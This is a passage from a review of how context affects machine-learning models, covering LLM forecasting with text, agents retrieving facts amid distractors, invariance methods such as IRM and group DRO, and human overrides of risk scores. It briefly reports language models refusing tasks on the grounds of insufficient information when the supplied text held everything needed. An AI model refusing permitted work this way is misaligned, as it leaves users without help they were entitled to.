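| Field | GPT-5.6, numbers only | GPT-5.6, with context | Best of the three systems, numbers only | Best of the three systems, with context | Best purely numerical model |
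|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 0.262 | 0.252 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
| Transport | 0.591 | 0.541 | 0.446 | 0.439 | 0.294 |
| Energy | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.242 | 0.173 |
| Weather | 0.447 | 0.356 | 0.280 | 0.282 | 0.298 |
| Health | 0.108 | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.068 | 0.074 |
| Finance | 0.189 | 0.176 | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.218 |

A purely numerical model called PatchTST, which the researchers trained on each series, was still clearly the best in transport and energy. In the other four fields, the best system with context beat every numerical model. But in weather and finance, at least one of the three systems also beat them all without context. On this measure, context changed the winner only in cryptocurrency and health, and the margin in cryptocurrency was tiny.

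The 49 improvements are also weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers scored the same forecasts with three measures of error, so there are only 18 separate pairs of results, all from six series. The weather result, for example, comes from the temperature at one airport. The researchers also kept only the cases with an event in the recent past. If one case in five had such an event and context made no difference to the rest, the average improvement across all cases would be about a fifth of the reported one.

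The two versions also differed in more than the events. The version with context included a description of the series, such as what it measured and where, and different advice on how to forecast. Knowing that a series is an airport's temperature could help even without any events. Separating these effects would require a test that includes the description and the advice but not the events.

Memorisation could also explain the apparent benefit of context. The bitcoin series ends in 2021, the Australian electricity series in 2015 and the pedestrian counts in 2020, so the language models may have been trained on these data. Naming the series could then help a model reproduce what it had memorised. Liu and colleagues did not test for this.

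Two examples show how context can help or mislead. In the health series, the American disease agency had switched from daily to weekly reporting. DeepSeek's forecast from the numbers alone smoothed out the next Friday's spike. Given the announcement of this change, it predicted the spike, and its error fell by 96.7%. In the energy series, a storm had cut off customers and reduced demand. Given this information, DeepSeek predicted that demand would stay low, and its error rose by 93.1%. The storm explained the earlier dip, but the forecast also depended on how long the repairs would take.

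Because numerical models are often better at the arithmetic, some researchers use the language model only to process the text. *TSFM Meets LLM* (Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CoCo, in which a language model makes several forecasts from the text and the past values. The median of these forecasts becomes one extra column for the numerical model Chronos-2, and their spread becomes another, so Chronos-2 can use information that previously had no column. A small spread indicates that Chronos-2 should rely more on the language model's forecast.

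Ram and colleagues report errors up to 12% lower than those of leading numerical and language models. They also found that feeding a numerical representation of the text straight into a forecasting model did not reliably help. (As an earlier section explained, such representations can lose the detail that matters.)

### Finding the right text

In all these tests, someone had already found the relevant text. In *Dr-CiK*, Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could find it themselves. They created 279 tasks and a shared collection of 10,342 documents written by language models. The useful facts for each task are spread over several documents. For example, a memo might announce that a branch will close on Tuesday, while a separate inventory lists the cash machine inside that branch.

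Most of the other documents are distractors. The researchers used five kinds, which might look like this for the cash machine:

| Kind of distractor | Example |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | The machine has a new coat of paint |
| Wrong variable | The closure will increase calls to the bank's helpline |
| Wrong entity | A different machine will close on Tuesday |
| Wrong period | The same machine closed last spring |
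| False history | Withdrawals always double on Tuesdays, although the data show no such pattern |

Five research agents searched the documents and wrote summaries, which then went to two forecasting systems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and MoiraiAgent, a forecasting agent built on Gemini.

| Source of the text | Useful facts found | Distractors avoided | Error, Gemini | Error, MoiraiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
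| No text | – | – | 0.341 | 0.357 |
| Correct text, supplied directly | – | – | 0.253 | 0.228 |
| Bench2Future | 3.3% | 22.7% | 0.649 | 0.539 |
| DrBench | 3.4% | 28.8% | 0.599 | 0.515 |
| Retrieval | 3.9% | 21.0% | 0.610 | 0.548 |
| OpenDR | 4.3% | 23.9% | 0.566 | 0.421 |
| Codex | 27.9% | 42.3% | 0.336 | 0.322 |

The correct text cut MoiraiAgent's error by 36%. Four of the five agents found less than 5% of the useful facts, and both systems did worse with their summaries than with no text. Even the summaries from the best agent, OpenAI's Codex, helped only a little.

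The agents were especially likely to cite documents with a false history, which they could have rejected by checking the past values. In the 80 tasks that experts had written, Codex also found fewer facts about the future (16%) than about the past (26%), even though information about the future helped most in *Context is Key*.

In a smaller test, removing the distractors from Codex's summaries closed about half the gap between forecasts made with no text and those made with the correct text. But Gemini's forecasts were worse with the full supporting documents than with no text, even though the documents contained the facts it needed, so someone or something has to extract the useful sentences first.

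Tang and colleagues think agents would probably do worse in practice, because the researchers' artificial documents lack the conflicting sources and unreliable claims of the open web. That is plausible, but the researchers also designed their distractors to mislead, and a bank's own files might contain far fewer documents that look relevant but imply the wrong forecast.

### Making text to train on

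Training a model to use text requires many series with useful text attached, and such data are rare. A news story from the same week may add nothing to the numbers. Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, suspect that this is partly why models with access to text often fail to beat models that use only numbers. Their solution is to generate the text:

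1. They take a stretch of a real series and divide it into a past and a future.
2. They show both parts to Llama-3.3-70B, which writes a plausible scenario that would help someone predict the future part.
3. GPT-5.2 forecasts the future part with and without the scenario, and they keep the case only if the scenario reduces the error.

This produced 7,433,239 cases for training and 904 for testing. The third step was too expensive to run on the training cases, so the researchers applied it only to the test cases. They then added a text component to Chronos and trained the resulting model, DoubleCast, on the unfiltered training cases.

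| Model | Error on the 904 test cases |
|---|---|
| Chronos, numbers only | 0.278 |
| DoubleCast, with text | 0.231 |
| GPT-5.2, with text | 0.217 |

DoubleCast's error was 17% lower than that of Chronos. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than DoubleCast, but it had an unfair advantage because the test contains only cases where the text had already helped GPT-5.2. In some of those cases, the text may have appeared to help only by luck. But luck can't explain all of the benefit, because the text also helped other language models, and text from a different case did not help.

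The gains on real data were smaller. On two datasets whose text came from outside this process, DoubleCast's error was lower than Chronos's, by 3% to 5% on one and 1% to 2% on the other. On a third, its error was clearly higher, partly because the forecasts covered longer periods than any in its training. After further training on these three datasets, DoubleCast beat Chronos in 11 of 12 comparisons.

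Text written with knowledge of the future may also teach a model to trust announcements too much. If banks cancel one in five planned closures, the forecast should keep a 20% chance of normal withdrawals. A model trained only on scenarios written to fit the outcome cannot learn this. Zheng and colleagues accept that their scenarios are cleaner than real context, and say their results do not estimate the gains to expect in practice.

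### When a request leaves out the decisive fact

Sometimes nobody has written down the decisive fact. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their temperature is 38 °C and asks whether they are ill. As before, the answer depends partly on whether they have just exercised. The chatbot could ask, assume that they have not, or give generic advice to see a doctor if they feel unwell. It could also cover both cases by suggesting that they rest and measure again if they have just exercised.

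Language models often make assumptions before they have all the context they need. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower than with the complete instruction. The models did almost as well as with the original when they received all the pieces in one message, so most of the drop came from spreading them over several messages. The models tended to attempt a full answer before they had the facts and then to keep their early assumptions. Because the simulated user supplied the pieces whether or not the model asked, the study is better evidence of the harm done by early assumptions than of how well models can ask for missing information.

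Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang tested that ability in *QuestBench* (2025). Each problem lacked one fact, and the model had to pick from a list the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Models that could solve the complete version of a problem could not always identify what was missing.

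A generic answer also contains assumptions. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2025), Chaitanya Malaviya and colleagues added details about the user to vague requests and found that this sometimes changed which of two models the judges preferred. Without these details, the models' answers tended to suit people in rich Western countries better than people elsewhere.

Developers also leave requirements out of the instructions they give models. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Chenyang Yang and colleagues found that models met these unstated requirements about 41% of the time. However, instructions with such gaps were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording. A chatbot that behaves well in testing could therefore stop doing so after an update. These studies all used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages may not apply to current models.

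Training may encourage models to answer instead of asking what the user means. People who compare two replies usually judge them immediately, when a complete answer looks more useful than a question. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi proposed simulating the user's next message and judging each reply by the conversation that follows. Their models' final answers then matched what different users had meant more often. Two people can mean different things by the same words, and this method deals with that kind of hidden context in preference data.

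### Relevant text ignored and irrelevant text followed

A model may not use the facts it needs even when the user supplies them all. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on long texts with new information, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an unfamiliar product. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models from late 2025 and earlier solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

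Those figures are low partly because the marking is strict. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria each, and an answer has to meet all of them to pass. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about a quarter of the tasks. A model that scores 23.7% could therefore still be using most of the text correctly. Whether that is good enough depends on the task, because missing one step in a safety procedure can matter more than getting all the others right.

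In one example, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro to plan an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods using a command that would skip the safety checks. The model correctly refused to use the command, which was not in the manual. But its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace permission, which was in the manual, and did not specify which drone to use.

Dou and colleagues found that the models ignored relevant text in 55% to 66% of failed answers and misused it in 60% to 66%, with many answers containing both errors. Higher-scoring models tended to ignore relevant text less often, but misused it about as often as the others. A few failures were refusals, typically on the grounds that there wasn't enough information, even though the text contained everything needed. A chatbot trained to ask more questions could make this mistake more often.

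Performance also fell as the texts grew longer, so adding every fact that might matter can make a model miss the one that does. Even short irrelevant text can cause errors. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added unrelated remarks, such as that cats sleep for most of their lives, to mathematics problems. Some remarks more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers had searched for remarks that would cause errors, so an ordinary aside is probably less harmful.

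A model that ignores all text can avoid being misled, but it also gains nothing from the right text. In the *Dr-CiK* tests, a forecasting model called Aurora had an error of about 0.48 whether it received the correct text, misleading summaries or no text. DoubleCast did use its text, and Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of removing that text or replacing it with text from another case.

| Test cases | Increase in DoubleCast's error with no text | Increase with text from another case |
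|---|---|---|
| Hard to forecast from numbers | 22.0% | 25.2% |
| Easy to forecast from numbers | 11.1% | 25.4% |

On the hard cases, DoubleCast's forecasts were only slightly worse with the wrong text than with no text. The harm was more than twice as large on the easy cases, because the past values already supported a good forecast and the wrong text made DoubleCast depart from it.

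## Training a model to rely on what holds in every context

The methods described so far try to supply the context that a model lacks. Another approach, which Yao and colleagues treat as the converse of adaptation, is to train a model to use only cues that mean the same thing in every context. Such a model needs no information about context and can't be misled when that information is wrong, but it is less accurate wherever the discarded cues would have helped.

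*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) contains the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which a developer trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the photographs stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network can do well by checking whether the ground is green. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

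A second collection of photographs might reveal the problem, but more photographs from the same collection would not. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass, compared with 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass varies, which suggests that it depends on where people took the pictures. The link between cows and their shape is the same in both countries. Developers usually shuffle all their data together before training, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this destroys the evidence of which links are stable.

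### Invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data and minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the environments separate. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which makes a prediction from them. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. IRM then solves

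minimise Σ_e Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

For common losses, the best classifier returns the average outcome given the features, so the condition means that cases with the same features have the same average outcome in every environment. Greenness does not meet the condition in the cow example because green ground is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other.

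The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here Φ makes the whole prediction and w is a number that multiplies it. If the slope is not zero, scaling the predictions up or down would lower the error in that environment, so the model does not suit it exactly. λ determines how much this matters compared with accuracy.

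The researchers tested the idea on Colored MNIST, where the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit belongs to the group 0–4 or 5–9. They deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and only 10% in the test environment.

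If the label, colour and shape are each coded as +1 or −1 and error is measured as squared error, the best prediction from colour alone on the pooled data is 0.7 × colour, and the best from shape alone is 0.5 × shape.

| Prediction | Error, environment 1 | Error, environment 2 | Slopes | Total with λ = 0 | Total with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.14 and −0.14 | 1.02 | 4.94 |
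| 0.5 × shape | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 and 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With no penalty, colour has the lower loss. But the best fit is 0.6 × colour in the first environment and 0.8 × colour in the second, so colour incurs a penalty and shape does not. Once λ exceeds about 12, shape has the lower total.

| Accuracy | Two training environments | Third environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow colour (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
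| Always follow shape (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Network, ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network, IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Network, ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM lost nearly 17 points in the training environments and gained 50 in the third. The last row shows that a developer who already knew colour was unreliable would have done better by removing it, but IRM is meant for cases where nobody knows which cue to remove.

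IRM still needs to know which environment each training case came from, and the link between an unreliable feature and the label has to differ between environments. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, its slopes would also have been zero and IRM would have chosen colour. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear models requires more environments as the number of inputs grows, for example more than seven with ten inputs and a representation that keeps five dimensions. Two were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear models. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) covers variants for data without environment labels. One of them, ZIN, learns how much weight to give each case in each of several assumed environments.

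### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Another method makes the model do as well as possible in the group where it does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study this approach, called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

minimise over θ the largest value, across groups g, of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | g],

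where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for its loss on one case. The earlier bounds on omitted variables also considered a worst case, but over unknown variables. Here a developer names the groups in advance and labels every training case with its group. The model does not need the labels once it is in use.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, recreates the cow problem by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. Another task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond celebrities are men. A third is to judge how two sentences relate, where words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. The groups are combinations of the label and the misleading cue.

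| Task | Ordinary training, all cases | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO with early stopping, worst group | Group DRO with early stopping, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Group DRO alone helped with the birds but had almost no effect on the other two tasks. A large network can memorise its training data, which brings its training loss close to zero in every group, so no group stands out as the worst. Stopping the training early prevents this. The worst group then gained 12 to 47 points over ordinary training, while the overall result fell by 1 to 4 points.

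What a model learns under group DRO depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the groups for the coloured digits were the two training environments, the model would learn to follow colour, because colour gives 80% accuracy in the worse environment and shape gives 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, minimising the worst environment's error is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. If the groups were instead the four combinations of colour and label, following colour would get every case wrong in two of them, so the model would learn to follow shape. But to define those groups, the developer must already suspect that the model might rely on colour. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that people can often anticipate such shortcuts, whereas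 tools that explain a finished model's predictions often fail to find unknown ones.

### Why ordinary training was hard to beat

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several environments to do well in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine of them under equal conditions on seven image datasets. Its test suite, DomainBed, holds out one environment at a time for testing and trains on the rest. Across 45,900 trained networks, no method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point in average accuracy.

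The results depended on how the researchers chose each method's settings, such as IRM's λ. In the table, the Colored MNIST figures are averages over all three environments, each hidden in turn.

| Method | All datasets, settings chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, same | All datasets, settings chosen on the hidden environment | Colored MNIST, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 68.9% | 58.5% |
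| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 69.2% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 61.2% |

IRM's advantage on the coloured digits appeared only when the researchers used labelled images from the hidden environment to choose its settings. Choosing them with images from the training environments favours settings that let the model use colour, because colour helps predict the label there. A developer therefore can't easily choose λ without labelled data from the new environment, and could also use any such data for training.

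The "ordinary training" in DomainBed also encouraged some invariance. On all but the two datasets of digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped and flipped the images, changed their colours or turned them grey. They describe this as a way of removing features, since a model can't rely on a colour that keeps changing. Some of the success of ordinary training therefore came from people deciding in advance which features the model should ignore.

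The choice of datasets also helps to explain the result. In all of them except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label is right for a given image. For example, three of the datasets use styles such as photographs and drawings as environments, and a dog is still a dog in a drawing. To analyse when information about the environment can help, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, compare the best classifier that receives only x with the best one that also receives a description of the environment. The gain in accuracy is at most the share of cases in which the two disagree. It is at least that share with each disagreement weighted by the informed classifier's margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities.

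The gain is zero for the thermometer, because exercise never changes the best guess. It is 40 points for the two fleets that replace compressors at different times, because a model that doesn't know the fleet can only guess about the middle 80% of compressors. Most of DomainBed's datasets are more like the thermometer, so a method's failure to beat ordinary training on them is weak evidence about problems where the right label depends on the environment.

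### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training has remained a strong competitor. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teterwak and colleagues in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, beat all recent methods on DomainBed.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods. The last column of the table is for a model trained on data from the new environment.

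| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors under different conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in different video collections | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

(The first two rows are for models that used video, sound and motion together.)

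Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for motor faults. However, the table lists the best method in each row, as identified after the test. A different method won in each of the first three rows, and MBCD, which was best in kitchens when the models used only video and sound, did slightly worse on motors than ordinary training. Without data from the new environment, a developer would not have known which method to pick.

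The gains are also not clear evidence that invariance helps. MOOSA, which did best on motors, trains the network on extra puzzles and balances the sensors. JAT, which directly trains the network to make its features indistinguishable across environments, gained only one point there. GMP combines both ideas and gained nearly eight, so the benchmark does not separate their effects.

Many current models start from a network already trained on a huge collection of images. The kitchen and cartoon tests used such networks. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) does too, fine-tuning CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on images and their captions. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 77.0% on three datasets, and adding the paper's specialised method raised the average to 78.1%.

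Such tests may be too easy. If the original collection included sketches, a test on sketches does not measure performance in a new environment. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that this kind of leakage often compromises evaluations of pretrained models, and that forcing a pretrained model to be invariant could erase useful features learned from varied data. Its method instead trains the model to recognise the environment while keeping that information separate from the classification.

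### When the right cue depends on the context

A stronger objection to invariance is that a cue may be misleading in one context and essential in another. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, give the example of a self-driving car that detects a car braking in the next lane. On an open road, the other driver may only be turning, and braking in response could cause a rear-end collision. At a pedestrian crossing, the other driver may have seen someone the self-driving car can't. It is therefore unsafe for a model either to always ignore the next lane or to always copy it.

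Ghosal and colleagues' alternative, Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction (ENP), works in three steps:

1. People mark which features matter in a small share of the training cases.
2. A first model learns from these marks to predict which features matter for any input.
3. A second model makes the actual prediction, after software has blanked out or scrambled the features that the first model rejected.

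They tested it on a version of Waterbirds in which 5% of the birds were blurred and cropped. The background is useful evidence when the bird is blurred but can only mislead when the bird is clear.

| Method | Information about context in training | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 67% |
| Group DRO | None | 60% |
| Group DRO with context added to the groups | All images | 73% |
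| ENP | 10% of images | 72.8% |

Group DRO without context did worse than ordinary training, though it is among the best methods on the original Waterbirds. Adding the context to its groups raised its accuracy by 13 points. ENP was no more accurate here, but it needed far fewer labels.

On real driving data from Waymo, ENP reduced the error in predicting a vehicle's path by about 5% compared with standard training. But the test scenes had been edited to remove every road user that people had marked as irrelevant, and ENP's training used the same kind of edit. The result therefore shows that ENP can learn to ignore road users that people consider irrelevant, but not how well the model would drive in ordinary traffic.

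ENP also has to recognise the context, and Ghosal and colleagues say they do not consider contexts absent from training. If the first model had learned to recognise crossings only by their painted stripes, it could miss a snow-covered crossing and cause the second model to ignore the braking car.

### When stability is worth the loss

In *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem*, Bounos, Groisman and colleagues (2025) defend invariance for fields such as medicine, where facts about a patient's background may be missing when a doctor uses the model, and their relation to the disease may differ from place to place. The researchers therefore propose using context during training but not afterwards.

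Their method looks for features W that satisfy

P(W | y, z) = P(W | y),

where z is the context. Among people with the same diagnosis, the features must not reveal anything about the context. Requiring W to be unrelated to z altogether would be too strict. If a disease is commoner among old people, any good predictor of the disease will also be related to age.

Their small example shows that this can mean more than deleting columns. Suppose there are two measurements, x₁ = z + noise and x₂ = y − z + noise, where y is the outcome and z is the context. Although x₁ measures only the context, it is useful because adding it to x₂ cancels the context, leaving x₁ + x₂ = y + noise. Similarly, someone can correct a scale that reads low if a second instrument measures the error. The method assumes that the outcome and the context affect the measurements in the same way everywhere, and the paper covers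 only linear features and normally distributed data.

Whether invariance is worth the loss of accuracy in the training environments depends partly on how often the model will meet an environment unlike them. With the coloured digits, a model that follows colour is right 85% of the time in the training environments and 10% in the third, while one that follows shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. If a share q of future cases comes from the third environment, the model that follows colour is right in 85 − 75q per cent of all cases. Following shape is therefore better once q exceeds about 13%, or at a lower share if mistakes in the third environment are especially serious.

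A model that can identify the environment could do better than either, because a cue that is wrong 90% of the time is very informative once reversed.

| Strategy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Always follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow colour, but reverse it in environment 3 | 80% | 90% | 90% |

Adaptation is therefore the better choice when the context is reliably known at the time of prediction and the developer has data, or a trustworthy rule, for each context where the model will be used. It is the only good choice when the correct answer differs between contexts, as with food stamps, whose rules vary by state.

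Training for invariance is the better choice when nobody can identify new contexts in time, relying on a shifting cue could cause serious errors, and the stable cues are good enough to use alone. It also requires either training environments that differ enough to reveal which cue shifts or someone who already knows. If only the mix of inputs will change, ordinary training on varied data is usually the sensible place to start.

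A developer can sometimes use a stable cue to find out how a shifting one has changed. Colour and shape agree in 65% of images in the first environment and 70% in the second, but in only 30% in the third. Measuring this agreement requires no labels. If shape is still right 75% of the time, and the two cues make their mistakes independently, 30% agreement implies that colour is now right only 10% of the time, so the model should predict the opposite of what colour suggests. But if shape had also become less reliable, the same calculation would give the wrong answer, and the developer could not detect the mistake from unlabelled images.

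## Leaving room for people who know the context

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. The formula gives a high probability, but an observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should overrule it.

The broken leg is private information and, like the bank branch's closure in the cash machine example, it is too rare for a model to learn its effect from the data. A person can tell without seeing past cases that someone with a leg in plaster is unlikely to go out for the evening.

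Paul Meehl gave the main argument against letting people overrule a formula because of context it leaves out. He reviewed studies that compared clinicians with statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it.

Suppose a formula predicts whether people will go to the cinema and is right 900 times out of 1,000. An observer overrules it for 20 people with broken legs and is right every time. The observer also overrules it for 50 people who look tired or whose film has had bad reviews, but the formula was right about 40 of them. Altogether, the overrides correct 30 mistakes and create 40, so the number of correct predictions falls to 890.

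The odds that this formula is wrong start at 1 to 9, so a fact about the case justifies an override only if it multiplies those odds by more than nine. A broken leg easily meets that threshold, but a bad review does not.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in an American city who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Their method accounts for the selective labels in bail data. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most chose their exceptions no better than at random. For example, if a fifth of the defendants the algorithm would release would go on to offend, about a fifth of those such a judge jailed anyway would also have offended if released.

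The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues report suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to dramatic recent events. A ban on overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but lose the best judges' knowledge. Allowing only the best judges to overrule the algorithm would be hard, because a judge with a few dozen overrides could have a good record by luck. Some judges may also have had aims that the measured outcomes leave out.

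A recommendation can also discourage people from using what they know. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone against a recommendation may expect more blame if that person then commits a crime.

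### Testing for private information

People can have useful private information and still predict badly, because they may misuse the information the algorithm also has. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded number X, a private number U and some noise. The algorithm uses the exact value of X. The expert notices only whether X and U are positive or negative, so the expert can be less accurate overall. But the expert's forecasts still contain information about U, which no algorithm trained only on X can supply.

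Comparing accuracy would miss this, so Alur and colleagues test whether the expert's judgment Ŷ still helps predict the outcome Y among cases with the same recorded inputs. If the expert adds nothing, then

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that Y and Ŷ are unrelated once X is known. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors in these pairs.
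3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the expert's two judgments if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and calculate how often the swapped judgments do at least as well as the real ones, counting ties as half.

If that happens rarely, the expert probably has private information.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract, where doctors had to decide whether to admit them. A standard risk score uses nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. Admitting a patient counted as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Discharging a patient counted as wrong if the patient died or had to return within 30 days.

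A pair of patients can affect the result only if the doctors admitted one and discharged the other, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome.

| Pairs compared | Doctors admitted the right patient | Doctors admitted the wrong patient | Probability of doing this well by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | Under 0.1% |
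| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | Under 0.1% |

In every row but the last, the patients in each pair had the same values for all nine facts. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the doctors' success.

A positive result does not prove that the doctors should decide alone. They admitted 86% of patients, made the correct decision 55% of the time, and caught 99% of the patients with bad outcomes. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients with bad outcomes.

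The result also doesn't show that the private information helps much. Of the 1,000 pairs, 44 were relevant, and the doctors got 42 of those right, where coin tosses would have got about 22. Getting about 20 more pairs right means about 40 more correct decisions among 2,000 patients, a gain of 2 percentage points.

Even if doctors' decisions predict outcomes among patients with the same score, this doesn't show that the doctors have information that must stay private. The hospital might already record a useful fact that the score leaves out, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners. The doctors may not even have noticed anything about individual patients. If one of the three hospitals received sicker patients and admitted more of them, admission decisions across the hospitals would predict outcomes among patients with the same score.

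Finally, a decision can change the outcome. A patient on a ward might be treated for bleeding that would have stopped at home, which would make the admission look correct. At these hospitals, a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually chose the treatment, and the data included patients who came back. Alur and colleagues argue that this greatly reduces the related problem of selective labels, but they acknowledge that their test does not account for judgments that affect outcomes.

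### College advisors and the limits of the test

The purpose of college advising is to change students' outcomes. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines a trial at Georgia State University that assigned 520 of 1,037 students to specially trained advisors, who held regular meetings and had software that flagged students at risk. After four years, these students' grade averages were 0.16 points higher than the others', and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. Of the eleven institutions in the wider trial, only Georgia State had significant benefits, so its results may not be typical.

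The advisors logged 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as telling a student to correct their schedule or see an instructor. Schechtman and colleagues adapted the test from *Auditing for Human Expertise* to check whether each intervention was related to later grades or persistence among students with similar records. Five interventions showed a relationship at the 5% significance level. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the interventions the advisors made were plausibly based on information the algorithm lacked.

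Passing the test is necessary for this kind of expertise but does not prove it. Suppose an advisor sends students to a tutor after hearing about trouble at home. Tutoring would then be associated with lower grades even if it had no effect. If tutoring helped all students equally, it would be associated with higher grades even if the advisor picked students at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish that advisors are choosing the students who benefit most.

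The advisors' 1,888 written comments mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances, which shows that the advisors had private information and considered it. To find out whether this improved the results, the university would have to let advisors choose interventions for some students and use another rule to choose interventions for the others. The risk scores from the time were also unavailable, so the test compared students by their recorded features rather than by the software's predictions.

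### Using human judgment where the model cannot tell cases apart

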